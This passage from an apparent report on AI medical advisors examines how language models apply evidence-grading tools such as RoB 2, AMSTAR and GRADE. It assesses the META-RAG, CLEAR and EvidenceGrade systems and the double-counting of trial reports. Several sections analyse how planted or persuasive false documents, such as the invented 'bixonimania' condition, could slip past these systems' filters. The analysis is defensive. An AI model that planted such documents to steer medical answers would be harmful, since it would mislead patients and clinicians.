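The models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested also tended to be too strict, but not in the same way. The o3 model identified 55% of the high-risk trials, while Gemini Flash 2.0 identified only 5%. All four models failed to retrieve published trial protocols, even after finding the correct registration numbers. Reviewers need the protocol to check for selective reporting under RoB 2, but substituting the reviewers' ratings for that domain hardly changed the overall agreement. The models' ratings were also inconsistent. When a second researcher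 gave them the same trials, the kappa between the two rounds was 0.34 to 0.52.

All these RoB 2 ratings date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Today's models are much stronger, and some may apply the tool better. But even a stronger model would have trouble agreeing closely with human ratings, because people do not agree closely with one another.

### Why trained assessors disagree

In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four people independently applied the tool to a random sample of trials, and their agreement was low. Nyrhi and colleagues put the usual kappa for trained people using RoB 2 at 0.15 to 0.20, barely above that of their best model. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers agreed on a joint rating for each of 46 trials,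 and those ratings differed significantly from Cochrane's.

Ratings differ partly because assessors apply RoB 2 differently. The tool is meant to rate one outcome at a time, since a trial may measure deaths reliably and pain badly. Minozzi et al. (2022) found that many published reviews applied it to whole studies instead. Two reviews can then give the same trial different ratings because one rated a single outcome and the other rated the whole study.

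Written instructions seem to help. In a follow-up, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues found that even very experienced assessors needed 168.5 minutes per study. The team then spent about 40 hours on a calibration exercise and writing instructions for its review. With this preparation, agreement rose from 0.11 on the first five studies to 0.42 on the remaining 11, and the time fell to 41 minutes per study. Practice probably accounts for some of the gain, and 16 studies is a small sample. Still, a developer would need to write such instructions only once for each type of question, and a model could then apply them to any number of trials.

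These disagreements make the models' scores hard to interpret. If the human ratings are very noisy, even a perfect assessor would get a low kappa against them. Noise cannot fully explain o3's low score, though, because the panel members agreed with one another much more (0.56) than o3 agreed with the panel (0.23).

### Checklists for reviews and guidelines

An advisor that finds a systematic review also has to decide whether to trust it. Assessors often use AMSTAR, a checklist of how well the reviewers did their work, such as whether they searched thoroughly. Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews*, gave 20 reviews to four chatbots. The best, Gemini, matched human experts on 70% of judgements with AMSTAR 2, the current version, and on 58% with ROBIS, which leaves more to the assessor's discretion. Some chatbots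 rated confidence in the reviews higher than the experts did.

Models do much better when every item is a plain yes-or-no question about what a report contains. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on 300 human ratings reached a kappa of 0.91 on such a checklist, which had 27 items. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, so the training and the simple questions must explain the high score. The two models tested in *Can AI assess literature like experts?* also came closest to human ratings on the tools with the clearest criteria.

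A report on a badly run study can still contain every sentence such checklists require. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review, includes two studies that compared models with people on AGREE II, a tool for judging guidelines. In both, the models gave higher scores. The average gap was 12.5% in one study and ranged from 22 to 60 percentage points across the tool's six domains in the other. When a guideline left out details, such as who had taken part in writing it, models tended to assume that it met the requirement. The review describes "a sensitivity to form over substance". For an advisor that has to resist persuasive documents, scoring too generously is a more serious error than scoring too strictly.

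Combining a model with a person works better than using the model alone. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings by models and by individual people on the original AMSTAR with a consensus between two human raters. Claude 3 Opus, the best model, matched the consensus on 74% of items, while a single human rater matched it on 89%. When the researchers accepted only the ratings on which the model and one person agreed, those ratings were 91% to 95% accurate. The remaining 27% to 30% of items, presumably the hard ones, went to a second person. An advisor answering a user in seconds has no second person, but it could treat disagreement between two models as a sign that its grade is doubtful.

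### Automating GRADE

A full GRADE rating combines several judgements like these, so errors add up. One example is URSE, a program that applies an adapted version of GRADE to systematic reviews of randomised trials. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) reports 63.2% agreement between URSE and human raters on 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44.

| Criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
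| Quality of the review (AMSTAR) | 98% |
| Imprecision (number of participants) | 97% |
| Inconsistency (a statistical measure of disagreement between trials) | 90% |
| Risk of bias | 73% |

If errors on the four criteria were independent and any one of them made the final grade wrong, the program would be right 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.73 = 62% of the time, which is close to its actual accuracy. Risk of bias accounts for most of the errors. Judging whether a flaw in a trial matters is much harder for a program than counting participants. URSE's developers advise against full automation and suggest combining the program with human raters.

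Trained people seem to apply GRADE fairly consistently. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) found that raters agreed more when they used GRADE than when they judged the evidence intuitively. The researchers concluded that two raters are enough for a reliable rating, and that discussing the evidence to reach a consensus did not improve reliability further. This is good evidence for giving an AI advisor explicit rules, because it would otherwise also rely on an overall impression. However, the raters were judging finished syntheses. An advisor would first have to find the studies, rate each one for risk of bias and pool the results, and it could make mistakes at every step.

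The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the system, is building an official tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developers turned the group's guidance into explicit decision rules for each criterion, which GRADE experts then validated. A first version is online, but the Working Group has not yet formally approved it. Features based on generative AI will come later. The tool is meant to support human raters, and the project's principles include transparency and human oversight.

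Other developers use fixed rules to limit what a language model can decide. *MetaRigor* (2026), a system that carries out whole meta-analyses, sets a minimum and maximum number of levels to take off for each of the five GRADE criteria. The total must be at least the largest minimum and at most the sum of the maximums, with a cap of three. A model picks the total, mainly to avoid penalising the same flaw twice, and a program checks that it is within the limits. If risk of bias calls for one or two levels and imprecision for exactly one, the model can choose moderate, low or very low, but not high, however impressive the trials sound. The limits still depend on the judgements about each criterion, so if a document misled the system in those judgements, the limits would move too.

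Some differences between grades come from choices that nobody has written down. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, lists what a reviewer must specify before an AI tool can rate certainty, including the exact question, the source for patients' baseline risk, the threshold the effect has to reach, and the share of high-risk studies that would justify rating down. Any of these can change the grade, as the threshold did for corticosteroids in pneumonia, so two assessors could both be right and still reach different grades. People who ask a chatbot about pneumonia will not specify a threshold, so the developer has to choose one and the advisor should state it.

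### Whether grades predict stable estimates

Even if everyone assigned the same grades, the grades would be of little use unless they predicted something real, such as whether an estimate will hold up as new studies appear. In 2016, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested whether grades predict this, using the version of GRADE that US Evidence-based Practice Centers use. They chose outcomes for which Cochrane reviewers had rated the evidence as high and prepared documents with varying amounts of evidence on those outcomes. Professional reviewers graded the evidence in each document, and the researchers checked whether its estimate agreed with the Cochrane one.

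The grades predicted whether estimates would remain stable only slightly better than chance. High-grade estimates were less stable than expected, and low-grade estimates were more stable than expected. An advisor that told users to expect a low-grade result to be overturned would therefore be claiming more than the grade supports.

Stability is an imperfect test of a grade, though, because a biased result can also be stable. If researchers had kept comparing coffee drinkers with other people without accounting for smoking, they would have kept finding more pancreatic cancer among the coffee drinkers. A low grade would have been correct even though the estimate stayed the same. Gartlehner and colleagues also used only outcomes for which the evidence eventually became strong, and early results on those outcomes may have been unusually reliable.

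### Transparency as the aim

Guyatt and GRADE's other developers would not regard disagreement between assessors as a refutation of the system. According to BMJ Best Practice, GRADE provides "a reproducible and transparent framework" for judgements that remain partly subjective. Assessors have to give a reason for each level they take off the grade, so a reader who disagrees can see which reason they dispute.

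This defence is reasonable for a guideline panel, whose members can read the reasons and argue about them, but it is harder to apply to an AI advisor. Guyatt wants AI tools to justify all their key decisions so that a person can check them, but adds that this person needs a deep understanding of GRADE. Someone asking a chatbot about coffee and cancer does not have that understanding, and may just find a detailed justification more convincing. The developer would have to do the checking, and could employ trained assessors to review a sample of the advisor's grades, criterion by criterion, and correct the instructions that caused the errors.

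## Three systems that grade evidence before answering: META-RAG, CLEAR and EvidenceGrade

In MedEvidence, telling models to grade studies did little to improve their answers, and the prompt gave them no rule for using a low grade. Other developers have made grading a separate step with fixed consequences. META-RAG scores articles and discards some of them before the answering model reads any. CLEAR has rules for when a web page may overturn an existing answer. EvidenceGrade, a commercial feature for clinicians, displays a letter grade with the answer.

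### How META-RAG scores an article

The name META-RAG combines meta-analysis with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches more than four million articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. It fetches 15 articles per question and gives a language model the best one to four.

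Each article first gets a reliability score, *r*, built up from three parts:

- The publication type earns 1 to 7 points, according to a ranking taken mainly from a nursing research textbook.
- The newest articles earn one extra point, and older ones earn less, in steps.
- A language model answers three questions about the study's methods, covering matters such as randomisation, missing data, bias and blinding.

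A later step measures how well the article fits the patient. A language model splits the user's question into the patient's background and the clinical question, then scores how closely the article's population, intervention and outcome match that background. The match, *T*, is a weighted sum of the three scores, and the final ranking score is

*S* = *r*² × *T*

Because reliability is squared, it affects the score more than the match does. An article with a reliability of 8 and a match of 0.5 scores 32. Halving the reliability to 4 and doubling the match to 1 lowers the score to 16.

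Most of this has a counterpart in GRADE. The publication type corresponds to the starting level, the method questions to risk of bias, and the match to indirectness. But the match doesn't cover what a treatment was compared with, so the trials that tested newer antipsychotics against an excessive dose of haloperidol would not be marked down for it. PubMed also holds abstracts, not full articles, and abstracts often omit the details needed to answer the method questions.

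GRADE has no equivalent of the recency bonus. Under GRADE, an old trial loses certainty only if something relevant has changed, as it did for the covid-19 antibodies. The bonus helps an advisor notice such changes, but it also helps anyone who plants a false claim, because planted documents are usually new.

### Discarding the article that disagrees

Between these two steps, META-RAG removes articles that conflict with the rest. It turns each answer option into a claim, and a language model labels each article as supporting the claim (*y* = 1), opposing it (*y* = 0) or irrelevant. The system then measures how much the articles disagree using the DerSimonian-Laird method, a meta-analysis technique for estimating how much the true effect varies between studies.

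Each of the *k* articles has a variance *v*, which expresses how uncertain its result is, and a weight *w* = 1/*v*. The formulas give the average stance θ, the weighted spread around it *Q*, and the heterogeneity τ²:

θ = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*

*Q* = Σ*w*(*y* − θ)²

τ² = [*Q* − (*k* − 1)] / [Σ*w* − Σ*w*² / Σ*w*], or 0 if this is negative

If the articles differed only by chance, *Q* would be about *k* − 1, so τ² measures the disagreement beyond that. META-RAG then leaves out each article in turn and calculates how much of the heterogeneity disappears:

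Δ = (τ² with all articles − τ² without this one) / τ² with all articles

The system keeps an article if its Δ is below a set limit. If Δ is at or above that limit, the article stays only if its reliability score is above a second limit. The system also calculates how far each article lies from a pooled estimate, but the published algorithm does not use this distance to decide which articles to keep.

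Suppose four documents support a claim, one opposes it, and every variance is 0.1, so every weight is 10. The average stance is 0.8, and *Q* is 10 × (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) = 8. The heterogeneity is (8 − 4) / (50 − 10) = 0.1.

| Documents | *Q* | Heterogeneity τ² | Reduction Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 8 | 0.10 | |
| Without the opposing document | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Without one supporting document | 7.5 | 0.15 | −0.5 |

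Removing the study that disagrees with the others eliminates the heterogeneity, while removing one that agrees increases it. The filter therefore drops the disagreeing study unless its reliability score is high. The heterogeneity calculation is the same whether that study is unsound or the only sound trial.

The likelihood ratios from the earlier illustration show how much this can distort the answer. Suppose the four supporting documents are independent, eloquent case reports with a ratio of 1.5 each, and the dissenting document is a well-run trial with a negative result and a ratio of 0.20/0.95. If the claim's probability starts at 10%, all five documents together raise it to about 11%, while the four case reports alone raise it to 36%.

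In this example the reliability score would probably keep the trial from being discarded, since randomised trials rank near the top of most evidence hierarchies. It would be less likely to protect a sound study of a lower-ranked type, such as the uncontrolled colonoscopy study, and it might well protect a forged trial. The whole defence therefore depends on appraising single studies, which both models and people find hard.

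The result also depends on the variance, which META-RAG does not measure. In a normal meta-analysis, each study's variance comes from its own data, so a large trial counts more than a small one. Sun and colleagues note that most articles do not report standard errors, and they give every article the same value. A trial with 12 patients then counts as much as one with 12,000. The main text does not give this value or the two limits, so the 0.1 in the example is an illustration.

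When all the variances equal *v*, the heterogeneity formula simplifies to the sample variance of the stances minus *v*. For one dissenter among *k* documents, that is 1/*k* − *v*. With five documents and a variance of 0.25, the result is negative, so the filter detects no heterogeneity that would lead it to drop a document. With a variance of 0.1, it detects a lone dissenter among five documents but not among ten or more. A filter meant to remove outliers should do the opposite, because a document that contradicts fourteen others is more of an outlier than one that contradicts four.

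If the documents split evenly for and against a claim, the method removes none of them. Two for and two against, for example, have a sample variance of one third, which doesn't change when any one document is removed, so every Δ is 0. The four hypothetical trials in *Core GRADE 3*, two showing a large benefit and two showing harm, would all reach the answering model. If most of the pages are planted, as they were among the passages that a standard ranking program chose in Amirshahi and colleagues' study, the true page is the outlier.

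GRADE assessors who cannot explain a disagreement keep all the studies and lower the rating. META-RAG instead filters out conflicting articles, so the answering model cannot report the conflict to the user. The filter may drop fewer articles than these examples suggest, because the published algorithm repeats the test for every answer option and never removes an article it has already accepted. An article dropped for one option can therefore be accepted for another.

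*Med-R²* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a related system, sorts documents into nine levels of evidence, worth from 9 points down to 1, and multiplies these points by scores for usefulness and document type. When documents contain conflicting facts, it filters out the ones with lower levels, so it would keep the sound trial however many case reports contradicted it. However, a randomised trial of colonoscopy with 200 patients would probably report no perforations, and it could displace the study of 97,000 patients that measured the real risk.

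### What META-RAG gained on exam questions

Sun and colleagues tested the system on multiple-choice questions, mainly from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. They compared it with giving the model no articles, a random selection of the retrieved articles, or the articles the model ranked highest.

| Model and number of questions | No articles | Random choice | Model's choice | META-RAG |
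|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.0-8B, 300 | 38.7% | 32.6% | 38.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5,000 | 35.1% | 28.8% | 28.5% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 | 50.6% | 47.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 5,000 | 58.4% | 56.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 5,000 | 62.1% | 60.3% | 60.2% | 64.3% |

The paper's abstract advertises an improvement of up to 11.4 percentage points. That is the gap between 44.0% and 32.6% in the first row, where the baseline is a random choice of articles that made the model worse than having none. Compared with no articles, the gain is 5.3 points, or 16 questions out of 300. (The text describes this baseline as "no evidence", although a table caption calls it unrelated evidence.)

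Even the 5.3-point figure overstates the improvement, because the researchers tried passing on one, two, three or four articles and reported the best result for each method, while the baseline without articles had only one result. Averaged over the four settings, META-RAG scored 40.5% with this model, 1.8 points above the baseline.

The larger test is more trustworthy. With META-RAG, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models scored more than 2 points higher than with no articles, the 7-billion one scored half a point higher, and the 1.5-billion one scored 4 points lower. Random articles lowered accuracy for every model in the table. So ordinary retrieval hurt accuracy on these questions, and META-RAG reversed the loss and added a little for all but the smallest model.

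The researchers also tested META-RAG on Llama with one step removed at a time. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 40.0% without the reliability scores, to 38.7% without the heterogeneity filter and to 34.7% without the match to the patient. These differences are rough, but reliability scoring, the step closest to quality appraisal, contributed least. META-RAG seems to have worked mainly by finding articles about the right kind of patient.

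None of this measures protection against persuasive but weak claims, because the researchers didn't plant any. Exam questions have settled answers, most of which a strong model already knows. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models scoring above 90% without articles may gain nothing from them. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model called Darwin had answered every MedQA question correctly by September 2026. The test can therefore no longer show improvement in the best systems.

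### When new evidence may overturn an old answer

A well-written web page can do the most damage when it changes an answer that was already right. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which describes a system from Yale University, has an explicit rule for this situation. The system has a model answer each question three separate times, once from memory, once from a fixed local collection of PubMed abstracts, 18 medical textbooks and Wikipedia, and once from a web search. A false web page therefore cannot affect the first two answers, whereas in most of the earlier experiments the model read the false document before it answered.

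The model labels each of eight web documents as high, medium or low quality. A verifier step then compares the three answers and their evidence. It can declare a consensus, keep the answer from memory or from the local collection, accept the web answer, or trigger another search.

If the verifier favours a web answer that conflicts with the others, an "override guard" checks the decision. The guard treats the answer shared by memory and the local collection as the default, or the answer from memory if all three differ. The web answer can replace the default only if the web evidence

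- directly addresses the question and the point of disagreement
- comes from sufficiently credible and relevant sources
- explicitly supports the new answer
- explains why the competing answer is less appropriate.

The software applies these principles in two stages. First, at least one of the web documents must have the label "high", or the guard rejects the new answer without searching further. If one does, CLEAR runs a second search aimed at the disagreement. The guard then accepts the new answer only if all of the following hold:

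- The results of the second search support it.
- The default answer is not better supported.
- The evidence fits the question.
- In a multiple-choice test, the evidence supports the exact option.
- No important conflict remains unresolved.

If any of these fails, the default stands.

A second mechanism, the "challenge audit", guards against the opposite mistake. When the verifier would keep a consensus that the web answer contradicts, the audit searches again and considers the challenge if there is at least one high-quality source or at least two medium-quality ones. Oddly, two medium-quality sources can reopen a consensus that the verifier would keep, but they cannot get a new answer past the guard even when the verifier would choose it.

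The rules work well for the covid-19 antibodies. In early 2022, a model's memory and its textbooks might both have supported using the drugs, while a web search would have found laboratory results on omicron and, later, the World Health Organization's (WHO's) recommendation against the drugs. The WHO's recommendation is authoritative, addresses the disagreement and explains why the older advice no longer applies.

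Bixonimania would have been harder to stop. The guard would probably have stopped it in spring 2024, when the only sources were blog posts and preprints. After November 2024, there was also a peer-reviewed article that called it an emerging condition, and a "high" label for that article would have been enough to start the second search. That search would have found the planted preprints and no opposing evidence, because researchers don't publish rebuttals of a disease they haven't heard of. The requirement that no conflict remain is therefore easiest to meet for a newly invented claim.

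A more general weakness of the quality labels is that they depend on a source's authority, recency and content type, so the model can assign them without examining how the investigators ran the study. An honest but badly run trial in a leading journal could get a "high" label. The default is also less independent than it looks, because models learn from Wikipedia and published abstracts during training. The guard therefore protects weak claims that are old enough to appear in both the model's memory and the local collection.

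### What CLEAR's results show about the guard

Wang and colleagues tested CLEAR with OpenAI's o3-mini and with Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. NEJM-QA uses questions from medical specialty exams, and MedRBench requires diagnoses and treatments based on published case reports. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult health conversations, with responses scored against doctors' criteria. The table gives scores out of 100 for the standard version of CLEAR.

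| Test | o3-mini alone | o3-mini in CLEAR | Qwen alone | Qwen in CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 92.4 | 92.7 | 72.2 | 80.0 |
| PubMedQA | 79.4 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 79.2 |
| NEJM-QA | 84.1 | 85.0 | 66.6 | 73.7 |
| MedRBench | 71.3 | 82.4 | 61.1 | 74.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.3 | 24.2 | 31.8 | 34.4 |

A version of o3-mini that used only the web evidence was 83.2% accurate over the first three tests combined, compared with 87.5% from memory alone. The full system, which had the same web evidence, scored 88.3%. So the web pages misled the model when it relied on them, and comparing its three answers more than made up for the loss.

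It is unclear how much of that is due to the guard. A plain majority vote would also have rejected a web answer that disagreed with the other two, and Wang and colleagues tested neither a majority vote nor CLEAR without the guard. They did test CLEAR without the follow-up search, which lowered Qwen's combined accuracy from 78.1% to 77.2%. The full system used the search 123 times and changed its answer 12 times.

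Qwen's large gains may also have come partly from GPT-4o, the stronger model that ran the web search, which could have passed on some of its own knowledge along with the pages. On 126 internal medicine questions, CLEAR with GPT-4o's search answered 14 more correctly than Qwen alone. With Tavily, an ordinary search service, it answered 5 more. On MedRBench, the search found the original case report for 60% to 78% of the questions, and a case report normally includes the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues reply that a good search engine should find such documents and that none of them contained the test question itself. That is a fair defence against the charge of cheating, but because the search could often find the diagnosis, the test is a poor measure of how CLEAR weighs conflicting evidence.

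HealthBench is the closest of these tests to what an AI advisor does, and CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score on it by more than a quarter. Wang and colleagues think the model's own answers were already good and the added evidence interfered with them. An extended version of CLEAR, with more planning and searching, avoided the loss. But its scores match those of the models alone to four decimal places for both o3-mini and Qwen, so it was probably just returning their original answers.

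As with META-RAG, the tests contained no planted weak claims. A direct test of the guard would use questions that the model answers correctly from memory, put a persuasive false page at the top of the web results, and count how often the answer changed with and without the guard. It would also need questions where the new page is right, because a guard that never let the answer change would score perfectly on the questions with false pages.

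### EvidenceGrade's letters

Of the three systems, EvidenceGrade has by far the most users but the least published information about its performance. OpenEvidence (2026) announced it on 10 July 2026 to grade the published evidence cited in the answers of its search tool for clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* reports that OpenEvidence had 915,000 verified US users that month, including more than 690,000 physicians. That number may grow, because the company has begun offering hospitals free system-wide deployment (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

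The available information about the method comes from the company. Daniel Nadler, its founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the system first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. A trained model weighs the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly they apply to the question. These criteria cover most of GRADE's reasons for rating down evidence, although Nadler did not mention publication bias.

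| Grade | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|
| A | The best designs that the question allows, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews or sound prospective cohort and registry studies; up-to-date guidelines that make strong recommendations also qualify |
| B | Appropriate designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples, surrogate outcomes or moderate imprecision |
| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
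| D | Case reports, case series, laboratory research or reasoning from mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

A well-conducted cohort study can earn an "A" if it is the best design anyone could achieve, but GRADE starts cohort studies at low certainty, so an "A" is not equivalent to high certainty in GRADE. A decades-long randomised trial of coffee and pancreatic cancer is unlikely, so a large cohort study that handled smoking badly might come close to the top grade unless the model noticed the confounding.

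Guidelines are a bigger problem because a strong recommendation can rest on poor evidence. For example, an answer citing the resuscitation guideline on chest compressions could get an A under the published definition.

At the other end of the scale, D is described as covering only designs such as case reports. GRADE assessors downgraded the six trials on mitral stenosis from high to very low, but these trials would probably get a B or a C because they were randomised. A clinician who reads the letters as GRADE ratings would therefore tend to trust the evidence too much.

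GRADE also rates the evidence for each outcome separately, whereas EvidenceGrade gives one letter to the evidence behind an answer. For early HIV treatment, a single letter could not be right for both deaths and the immune reaction.

OpenEvidence's announcement presents the letter grade as information for the clinician and does not mention any effect on the wording of the answer. If the grade has no such effect, a persuasive but weak study can still shape the advice, and the protection depends on the clinician noticing a C or a D and becoming more cautious. Many clinicians will know how to do that, but they will also be busy and may miss the grade.

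### Published evidence on the grades

OpenEvidence calls EvidenceGrade "a starting point" that should improve with feedback from clinicians. Its announcement doesn't report how often the letter grades match the ratings of trained assessors, and no independent test of the grades seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Such a test would need several assessors for each question because assessors disagree among themselves.

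iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE* discusses the problem in the most detail. It reports that OpenEvidence called the feature a "first attempt" and openly acknowledged its weaknesses. An automatic search can miss relevant studies, especially negative ones, and the system can count several papers on the same patients as independent evidence. iatroX has an interest in stressing these faults because it sells a similar product, but they would affect any system that grades in seconds.

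iatroX's companion article, *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?*, proposes comparing the letter grades with ratings from GRADE-trained reviewers and existing Cochrane reviews, outcome by outcome. It also proposes testing whether clinicians who see an A become less likely to open the sources, and whether they mistake the letter for a recommendation to act. These are sensible suggestions, but OpenEvidence has a partnership with Cochrane and shows its reviews to users. Testers would need to block those reviews, as Jung and colleagues did for SciConBench, because otherwise the system might just copy Cochrane's ratings.

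Independent researchers have tested OpenEvidence's answers rather than its grades. A systematic review of early evaluations, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, calls the evidence heterogeneous. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study that found errors in the tool's answers about medications, including a dangerously high dose and misread research. An accurate grade would not have prevented such errors, because an answer can cite excellent trials and still get the dose wrong.

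### Separate scores for the evidence and the answer

Trip Database, a search engine for clinical evidence, designed a scoring system around this distinction. In April 2026 it was testing two scores, each from 1 to 3, for its question-answering tool AskTrip. Evidence Strength depends on study type, consistency and directness, and is lower if a trial, review or guideline has methodological faults. Answer Quality depends on whether the answer addresses the question, represents the evidence faithfully and expresses appropriate confidence.

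Trip Database gives the example of someone asking whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as regular petroleum jelly. The search found almost no direct evidence, and the closest article covered a different concentration for an unrelated condition, so Evidence Strength was 1. The answer still explained the chemical difference, described how salicylic acid breaks down thickened skin and noted that direct comparisons were lacking. It scored 3 for Answer Quality.

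The person asking needed to know that one product contains an active ingredient and the other does not, a fact that can be established without a trial. An advisor that refused every question with an Evidence Strength of 1 would have withheld a correct and helpful answer.

The second score also lets an advisor penalise overconfidence. Copilot's description of bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" would deserve a 1 for both scores. An answer explaining that the only support came from two preprints, one of which described "made-up individuals", would still get a 1 for Evidence Strength but could get a 3 for Answer Quality. If the advisor showed only an evidence grade, as EvidenceGrade does, the two answers would get the same grade.

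## When one trial is counted as two

iatroX described several weaknesses in EvidenceGrade, including that it can count multiple papers on the same patients as independent evidence. This would undermine any grading system, because agreement between studies adds certainty only if they are independent, so that a chance result or bias in one does not carry over to the others.

In the earlier illustration, a positive trial with a 20% chance that bias alone made it positive had a likelihood ratio of 3.5, which raised a claim's probability from 10% to 28%. A second, independent trial of the same quality multiplies the odds by 3.5 again and raises the probability to 58%. But if the second paper only reanalyses the first trial's patients, its result would probably have matched the first paper's whether or not the treatment works. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the probability should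 stay near 28%.

Reports can also be partly dependent. If the errors in *k* reports have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another, the reports are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that this is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than 2.

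Counting a trial twice can distort a GRADE rating. The pooled result seems to include more patients than it does, so the confidence interval is too narrow. The two papers also agree because they report the same trial, which makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. An assessor who reads only one of the papers may find nothing wrong, because each may accurately describe a sound trial.

### Studies and publications

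One clinical trial often produces several papers, such as the main results, a subgroup analysis and a longer follow-up. *Chapter 5* of the Cochrane Handbook, the manual for Cochrane reviewers, requires them to collate all reports of a study and to treat the study, not the report, as the unit of interest (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024). Reviewers should keep the secondary reports, which may contain useful details about how the investigators ran the study, but they must choose and justify which report to take the results from.

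Reports of the same trial can be hard to link because they may have no authors in common, may not cite each other, and may even report different results. A trial registration number is one of the most useful clues. Reviewers also compare authors, sponsors, hospitals, doses, dates and numbers of participants, and sometimes have to write to the investigators.

Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, measured how duplicate publication affected the evidence on ondansetron, a drug for vomiting after surgery. Nine trials had been published 23 times, in whole or in part, and almost none of the papers made this clear. Four pairs of papers on identical trials had completely different authors. The duplicates accounted for 28% of the ondansetron patients in the published trials.

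In the most duplicated comparison, the 19 original reports showed that doctors had to treat 6.4 patients to prevent vomiting in one. Adding six duplicates lowered this to 4.9, so the drug seemed to spare about 20 patients in 100 instead of 16. The estimate changed because the duplicated trials had unusually good results, with 3.9 patients treated for each one who benefited, compared with 9.5 in the other trials. Double counting therefore made the drug look more effective and the estimate more precise.

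### Three papers on erenumab

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow the Cochrane rule, using 14 "clinical families" that each contained one medical claim and a set of published reports. One claim was that erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines compared with placebo in adults with episodic migraine. The initial evidence was the first report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then used a later analysis of STRIVE and the first report of a separate trial, ARISE.

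In the recognition task, the model received the initial evidence and both additional papers, and had to choose the paper that added independent evidence. The researchers ran this task five times for each order of the papers. In the aggregation task, the model received the initial evidence with only one additional paper, judged how well the combined evidence supported the claim, and could mark the addition as "independent corroboration". Every call started fresh, so the model could not use its answer from one task in the other.

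OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly chose ARISE in all 10 recognition calls, but in all 5 aggregation calls it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration. It did the same in two other families, on asthma and kidney disease. When the researchers instead added an exact copy of a report, or nothing, it treated the evidence as duplicate or unchanged in all 45 calls.

The small model Qwen3-4B also recognised the independent trial every time in these three families, but made the aggregation error in both families where it gave valid answers. Ministral-3-8B did the same for erenumab. Gemma3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B chose the right paper in only half of the recognition calls, which a model could achieve by always choosing the paper in the same position.

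### Recognising a criterion and using it

The prompts may explain part of the gap. The recognition prompt defined independent evidence as evidence from a distinct study, trial or group of participants, and excluded follow-up reports and subgroup analyses of the same study. The aggregation prompt had no such definition, so GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean support from another paper.

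The aggregation prompt did define evidence that was "out of scope" or that "conflicts" with the claim, and GPT-5.5 used both categories well. It disregarded favourable results that did not fit the claim in 15 of 15 calls and registered opposing results in another 15 of 15. These judgements resemble GRADE's criteria of indirectness and inconsistency. The prompt did not spell out the one criterion that the model missed.

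A follow-up test on the kidney disease family supports this explanation for GPT-5.5 but not for Qwen3-4B. The researchers added the rule that another report from the same trial can add detail but not independent corroboration. With this rule, GPT-5.5 made no errors in five calls, while Qwen3-4B still made the error in all five. Qwen3-4B also made the error when the prompt stated how the two reports were related. It could identify the independent trial, but doing so did not change its verdict.

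The researchers then tried a more procedural instruction on two later families, one about starting HIV treatment early and one about immunotherapy for lung cancer. The model had to use identifiers in the input to group the reports by trial before making its combined judgement, and it could not count several reports from one trial as studies that corroborate each other. The table shows how often each model wrongly marked a second report from the same trial as independent, before and after this instruction was added.

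| Model | HIV treatment | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, then no valid answers |
| Ministral-3-8B | No valid answers | 5 of 5, then 0 of 5 |

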